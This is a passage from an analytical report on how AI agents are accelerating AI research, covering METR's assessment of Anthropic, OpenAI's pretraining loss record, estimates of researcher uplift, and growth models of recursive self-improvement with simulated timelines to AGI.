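A repeat of the test would need more runs. If the true difference and the variation between runs are similar to those in the table, the formula used earlier for robot trials gives about 11 runs per method on the first test set and 8 on the second. These figures are rough because they are based on only three runs of each method. Both methods would also need the clearance limit, because without it the safety comparison would involve a hazard that neither could measure.

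The repeat should also use new families of tasks. Yang and Xu's two test sets contain the same eleven families, and the researchers saw results from both before finishing the procedure. Zhou and colleagues warn that reusing test results to choose changes can make a test less independent, even if the system never sees the tasks. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the procedures both on the same recorded experience and on experience that each collects for itself. This would show whether a new method learns more from failures or collects more useful ones.

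A real arm would be a harder test of what the robot learned. The simulated arm goes exactly where the model sends it, so it can do a whole pick-and-place without looking. With a real arm, objects slip and movements are less accurate, so the checks that the robot learned to skip may be worth doing.

Even if the new method clearly outperformed the old one, that would establish only one step of improvement. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, require that an improver, once improved, help produce its own next improvement. In Yang and Xu's system, the new method guided changes to the rules and facts, but a fixed procedure still controlled how methods were rewritten. To show that improvement compounds, Chen and colleagues would want repeated comparisons in which the advantage grows with each new improver.

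Even a single comparison between two methods would be slow on a real arm. One short improvement run and its final tests take up to 534 attempts, so ten runs of each method would take more than 10,000. At 52 seconds an attempt, that is about 150 hours, not counting the time to reset the table.

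## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research avoids most of the delays that make robots slow to test, because it tests software. Suppose an agent is testing whether a different schedule for adjusting a model's weights would improve training. It trains two small models, one with the current schedule and one with the new one, and measures how well each predicts text that neither has seen. If the new schedule does worse, the agent drops it. Nobody has to reset physical objects between trials, and with enough chips the agent can try dozens of schedules at once.

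This is digital grounding by Foster-McBride's definition, since the results of a real training run can contradict what the agent expected. It is also the strongest current case, because the work being corrected produces the next model. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, an AI company's improvement procedure Φ consists of its staff and their agents, and a new model changes Φ when it takes over the agents' work. The company is getting better at improving its models if each new Φ achieves more with the same people, chips and time.

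A full training run takes weeks or months, so researchers can't do one for every idea. They test ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones, but the corrections they get from these tests can be misleading, much like those from robot simulators.

### What agents do and what people still decide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes in detail how the company uses its Claude models to build their successors. Automation has gone furthest on tasks where a person has already set the goal.

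In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Agents can also diagnose faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

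Agents are also very good at running experiments towards a fixed target. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

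This is fairly close to a matched comparison, since successive models start from the same code and pursue the same goal. But the starting code was far from optimal, since it could be made 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent speedup of a kernel in real use is probably a better guide to how much faster a company's production code could become.

Designing experiments is harder to automate, but agents have begun to do it. Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly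 to models of production size, which is the risk with small experiments. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The increase suggests that the models are improving, if the judge is fair. It doesn't show that they are better than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

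People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic argues that this may not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for a lot of engineering. But experiments still need chips, as Anthropic acknowledges. If agents can propose a thousand experiments and there are only enough chips to run a hundred, choosing well matters more than it did before.

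### How much more each researcher produces

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, the company polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

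There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In an early 2025 experiment, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly allowed or forbade experienced software developers to use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent, but it had slowed them down by about as much. The average overestimate was 40 percentage points, according to METR's later survey of AI use (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who know about this result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

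AI has improved a lot since early 2025, and a follow-up experiment by METR (2026) showed signs of a speedup. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for developers who had also been in the first experiment and 4 per cent less for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

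Anthropic had also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because calibrated answers are hard to get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. The March poll has the same calibration problem.

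### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another way to study acceleration is to measure how fast models improve, rather than ask researchers how fast they work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach, with much better access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

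METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The result depends quite a lot on how one analyses the data:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
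|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

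Including scores from newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those scores also make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes one could argue from the public models alone. METR saw such scores, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

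The cause of the speedup is much less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and says that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

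Outsiders can debate the growth rate, but they mostly have to take this attribution on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

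A rival explanation is that the models have changed. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023. The pattern fitted the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Because they arrived partway through METR's comparison period, the average pace in that period may be too low a baseline for the following year. This could account for some of the doubling, but it would not explain why progress sped up again in late 2025.

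Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July.

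### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, presents the company's record on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 4 has the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely continuations. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. Pachocki argues that better prediction underlies most of what modern AI can do.

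In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent.

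Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the training run, suggest a slowdown instead. The test is also hard to game, because the text is fixed and a model can't improve its score by changing what it writes. But 13 models over four years leave few data points after the break. The loss also doesn't show why prediction improved, since larger training runs, better data and better algorithms would all lower it, whether people or agents were responsible for them.

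Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that capability grows seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Those effects are large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

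Neither the Epoch index nor a second capability index, MCI, shows the break in OpenAI's record. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use a longer output. If earlier models had gained mainly by learning to reason at greater length, for example, capability could have risen steadily while loss barely moved. METR says its note on the hypothesis was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For now, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

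### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, how much has it sped up the researchers? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the answer is about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability comes from both training compute and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If 60 per cent of earlier progress came from algorithms and 40 per cent from compute, doubling the total takes (2 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 2.7 times the old rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
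2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. If labour and chips matter equally, quadrupling labour alone only doubles the output. Labour must therefore speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the faster pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at perhaps 10, though she says that it could be substantially more or less.

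A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts from the other end, with the eightfold rise in merged code. His estimate covers only the help that researchers get from coding agents. Suppose they used to spend a share β of their time on code, and now produce M times as much of it. In the simplest model, the uplift is

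U = M^β

If β is one half and M is 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The exponent β is an elasticity, so a 1 per cent increase in code raises a researcher's total output by about half a per cent.

The estimated uplift depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code substitutes poorly, researchers will shift their time to whatever is holding them up. They can then merge eight times as much code only if agents have made coding far faster (23 times in one of Kwa's cases), which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code substitutes well, researchers will spend most of their time on it, so a speedup of about 5 is enough to produce the same amount. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

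The value of the extra code matters more. If agents speed up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Code may also be longer than necessary. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83, a rough central figure, lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, partly because it is fun. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues think he relies too heavily on a single measure.

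Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 look irreconcilable, but much of the gap comes from the conversion between labour and progress. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55. The table compares it with Cotra's first two steps, using the 60 per cent share from the example above and leaving computing power unchanged:

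| Researcher uplift | Pace of progress under the rule Kwa cites | Pace under Cotra's first two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March poll) | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 times | 2.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 times (Cotra's estimate) | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

Under the rule that Kwa cites, his modest uplift would already produce the 1.7-fold pace that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Under Cotra's steps, the same uplift would produce only a 1.3-fold pace, slightly below METR's lowest headline figure of 1.4 for models from all developers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, falls between these two methods. It estimates that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and describes such an uplift as very unlikely at the time.

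Kwa's estimate is also for an earlier date, the second quarter of 2026, so it leaves out several months of further improvement. It assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other research work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report a 12-fold uplift from internal models, which fits her figure well. But these reports are again people's estimates of their own productivity, so they add little support for her figure.

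Neither researcher has measured uplift directly. A laboratory could do so with a matched comparison, giving similar projects and equal computing power to researchers with older and newer models, then comparing what they find. This may be hard to arrange, since METR has found that many developers no longer want to work without AI.

### Tasks without clear answers

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of time horizons on 20 November. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update added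 tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Results are much weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score, and the score for a choice such as which research direction to pursue may take months to arrive or never be clear.

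Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems harder for models than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's published data on how its researchers use AI with time horizons predicted from benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's own work. For Google, it is 41 times as long. Some of this gap must come from the prediction, which converts a general index into hours, and from the messiness of real projects.

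Rapid acceleration would still be possible if the gap were constant, since both horizons could double at the same rate. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than predicted between June and October. If that continues, benchmark trends will increasingly overstate how much AI helps with research. So METR's doubling does not mean that the pace of all AI research is doubling, and METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks.

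None of these gains seem to have come from physical experience. The agents learned from tests, timings, loss measurements and the results of training runs, and none of the evidence involves a robot or a physics simulator. This is strong evidence against the view that AI can't help to improve itself until it has a body. It is consistent with the narrower claim that a system needs outside correction, since the largest gains are where correction is fast and reliable. But fast and reliable checks also make gains easier to detect, which partly explains this pattern.

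The pace of progress still partly depends on the supply of chips and electricity. Anthropic lists both among the things that could stall progress. More capable agents would make the shortage worse by proposing more experiments than the chips can run.

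## When feedback makes growth accelerate

A technology that helps improve itself doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have for decades run the tools engineers use to design better chips. Despite this feedback, the industry has needed more and more research effort to keep improving chips at a steady rate, because each advance makes the next harder to find. The same could happen in AI research.

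*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback must be to overcome this rising difficulty.

### From efficiency to capability and back

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance. If a new method halves the computing power needed, A doubles. Measured by the time needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, A grew by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

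How much A increases each year, written dA/dt, depends partly on A itself. The model describes this with an elasticity, the percentage change in dA/dt when A rises by 1 per cent and staff and chips stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling A raises the yearly increase by about 41 per cent. The yearly increase would have to double for A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, so the percentage growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which this elasticity is well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1 if AI plays no part in the research.

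AI adds a second route. A higher A makes models more capable, and more capable models help to find improvements faster. If C stands for capability, the two routes add up to

total elasticity = (direct effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of C on dA/dt) × (effect of A on C)

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A directly raises dA/dt by 0.5 per cent. It also raises C by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in C raises dA/dt by 0.5 per cent. The total effect is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth still slows, though less than it would with the direct effect alone. If better agents raise the effect of C on dA/dt to 0.8, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.14, and growth speeds up with no extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

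Under this condition, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for growth to accelerate. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but progress could slow even with AI doing all the research if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. Growth could also accelerate while people still did part of the work.

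### Three kinds of growth

Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. If the total elasticity is a constant e, then

dA/dt = 1.1 × A^e

where 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3, rounded. Small differences in e soon become enormous:

| Years | A if e = 0.8 | A if e = 1.0 | A if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
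| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 5 | 41 | 243 | no finite value |

At 0.8, the pace falls from 3-fold a year to about 1.7-fold after five years. At exactly 1, A triples every year for ever. At 1.2, the first tripling takes 10.8 months and each later one takes about 20 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many triplings therefore fit into about 4.6 years, when A becomes infinite.

No real system could follow this curve to the end, because an infinite A would mean training a model with no computing power. Even after four years, a training run that used to cost $100 million would cost about $2,600. The sixteenth tripling would take 12 days, but pre-training a large model takes weeks or months. The equation leaves out this delay, so every improvement takes effect at once. It also keeps the elasticity constant, although improvements can run into physical limits or use up the easy ideas.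 A total above 1 therefore means that growth speeds up until something brings the total back down.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI companies by rearranging it into three factors whose product must exceed 1. "Research effort" combines people, AI agents and the chips used for experiments.

- The return to research is the percentage rise in A that follows from a 1 per cent rise in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper puts the return at about 1.
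- The second factor is the response of capability to efficiency. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates an elasticity of about 6.5, which means that tripling A adds about 7 points.
- The last factor is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

If tripling A adds 7 points and each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, effort almost triples. That is roughly enough to triple A again without hiring anyone or buying more chips. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for this to happen, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

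The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about what 9 per cent compounded over 16 points gives. On these numbers, the loop isn't yet strong enough for growth to accelerate by itself.

This is a rough calculation, even by the standards of the field. The fourfold uplift comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be too high. It also measures how much more people produce, which is only part of research effort. The threshold is no firmer, because it depends on how fast efficiency and effort have really been growing:

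| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 0.6 | 25% |

The first row uses the paper's values. The tenfold figure in the second row is another estimate from the paper, covering improvements to all of training, not just pre-training. With that estimate, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The sixfold figure is hypothetical, but effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

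### What METR's measurement changes

Seven weeks after the paper, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. A loop below the threshold would also speed up progress, so this doesn't prove that the loop has passed it. At 9 per cent per point, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to reach the threshold of 15. Suppose new staff and chips raise A by 1 per cent. The more capable models then add another 0.6 per cent, which leads to a further 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent.

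Algorithms would therefore improve up to 2.5 times as fast as they would with staff and chips alone. If algorithms accounted for 60 per cent of earlier progress and training compute for the rest, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, close to METR's estimate. So the measured doubling is about what Cunningham and colleagues' model predicts for a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would slow again.

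The timing suggests a somewhat stronger feedback loop, since the full effect takes many rounds to build up and Anthropic's pace doubled within about a year. But part of that increase may have been a one-off boost from the first really useful coding agents.

The increase in each researcher's output is more informative. The table spreads three estimates from the previous section over the same 16 index points: 2.5 from Kwa, 4 from Anthropic's staff survey, and 10 from Cotra.

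| Researcher uplift | Gain per point if all research effort rises as much | Gain per point if labour is half of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6% | 3% |
| 4 times | 9% | 4% |
| 10 times | 15% | 7% |

Cotra's figure would put the loop at the 15 per cent threshold, but only if chips didn't limit research. In her calculation, she gives labour and chips equal weight, which halves the gain to about 7 per cent. The newest models in October 2026 were probably also more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be even lower.

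However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the uplift went from 4 to 10 over the latest six points, it grew by about 15 per cent per point. Testing this would require measuring uplift in the same way at two recent dates.

The paper's conclusion is therefore still a best guess, but it is less certain than it was in September. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's co-authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

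### Harder ideas and tasks left to people

There is already some evidence that agents run out of easy ideas. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors also compete to train faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that human work cost roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of speedup. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on code that people had already optimised heavily, so a company's own research may offer more room for improvement. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

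Duplicated work also limits how much adding agents helps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of an algorithm adds almost nothing. A million agents built on the same model might be especially prone to this because they would tend to have the same ideas.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Some growth models make the further mistake of treating a weak researcher as a fraction of a strong one. The paper objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

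Making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does soon stops speeding up research. If people still have to do tasks that used to take 10 per cent of their time, research can never go more than 10 times as fast, even with unlimited agents doing the other 90 per cent. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining tasks too, and these are likely to be the ones that depend most on judgement.

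### Can labour replace computing power?

A larger automated workforce might overcome a shortage of chips by designing better experiments and testing ideas on smaller models. If it can't, extra labour will make little difference once all the chips are in use.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on this question. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Their equation for algorithmic progress is

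dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ is the direct effect of A, F is research effort from labour and chips, and λ describes how well people and agents can work in parallel. With λ at 0.7, doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only 62 per cent. Suppose φ is 0.5 and AI can do everything a human researcher does. With the number of chips fixed, the total elasticity depends on how easily labour can replace them:

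- If labour replaces chips easily, the total is φ + λ = 1.2, and growth explodes.
- In the intermediate case, with labour and chips equally important, only half of λ counts. The total is 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, so growth slows.
- If labour can't make up for missing chips, only φ is left. The total is 0.5, and growth slows even more.

The same assumptions about ideas and teamwork can lead to an explosion or a slowdown. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion. A software-only explosion is therefore unlikely if labour can't replace chips.

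Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing power and employees can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and values above 1 mean that one input can replace the other fairly easily.

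But AI models also grew much larger in that period, so a useful experiment may have needed more computing power too. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counted only experiments close to the size of the best current models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. The estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour doesn't help without extra experiments.

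Neither estimate is very reliable. Both come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, some with estimated salaries. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixed the number of large experiments a company could run, and the estimate near zero may mostly reflect this. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third ratio also looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

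A better test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Methods that need bigger models, and components with ceilings

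Chips could also become a bottleneck in training itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that pre-training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best new methods apparently help only at large scale. In an extreme version of this bottleneck, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms, while doubling both raises it to 400.

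This may exaggerate the problem, since researchers have had good reason to look for methods that suit ever larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would try harder to get more from small training runs, and AI systems that do research could do the same.

Progress also slows when AI speeds up only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, split equally between two necessary steps, and agents are good at improving only the second. If they cut the computing power that step needs by a factor of 10, the total falls to 55 units. Cutting it by a factor of 100 lowers the total only to 50.5. The first step still takes 50 units, so efficiency can never quite double. Some components also have their own limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

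Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while agents work through the parts they are good at, then stalls until they learn to improve the rest. Agents probably help most where checking a result takes little compute, as when they make a trained model run faster. Testing whether a new network design is better takes much more compute, because someone has to train the network. A growth spurt could look just like lasting acceleration for a year or two, so METR's doubling doesn't rule one out.

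### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, which may not be the same as AI that is good at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into algorithmic progress.

Suppose the total elasticity for the narrow loop alone is 1.2, so that A accelerates. Broad capability might respond less as A rises. If its response shrinks by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in A, the corresponding figure for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate while growth in broad capability slowed.

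The fastest progress would probably come in software, mathematics, games and other areas where a program can check the answer. Fast progress in these areas alone would be a big change. Cunningham and colleagues mention solutions to old mathematical problems and chemistry breakthroughs that lead to new materials, alongside slow progress on messier work. The previous section described an early version of this pattern, in which models made training code 52 times faster but failed to design useful evaluations.

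The paper's own calibration may also reflect narrow capability more than the ability to choose research directions, because most of the benchmarks behind its index consist of tasks with clear answers. If models gain several points on the index without getting better at choosing directions, a loop that depends on those choices will be weaker than the index indicates.

An AI that is only good at optimising benchmarks might still discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep updating their weights after release. Either discovery could make it much easier for models to acquire broad skills.

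### A reproduction number for improvements

Cunningham and colleagues' model has no delay between finding an improvement and using it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds one. His central quantity works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people that each infected person infects:

R = potential gain × share that survives ÷ hardening

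The potential gain is how much a rise in capability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way. Only a share of that gain survives, because some of the agents' results fail tests, wait for human review or never make it into the next model. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. With a potential gain of 3, a surviving share of 0.5 and hardening of 2, R is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If better testing raises the surviving share to 0.9, R becomes 1.35, and improvements grow from one cycle to the next.

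Extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing R, and R can pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary. According to Burtsev, rapid growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A better sign than any single measurement of pace would be that each improvement in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

Burtsev then simulates a field with a fixed limit, where research gets harder as AI approaches that limit. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts.

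| Potential gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

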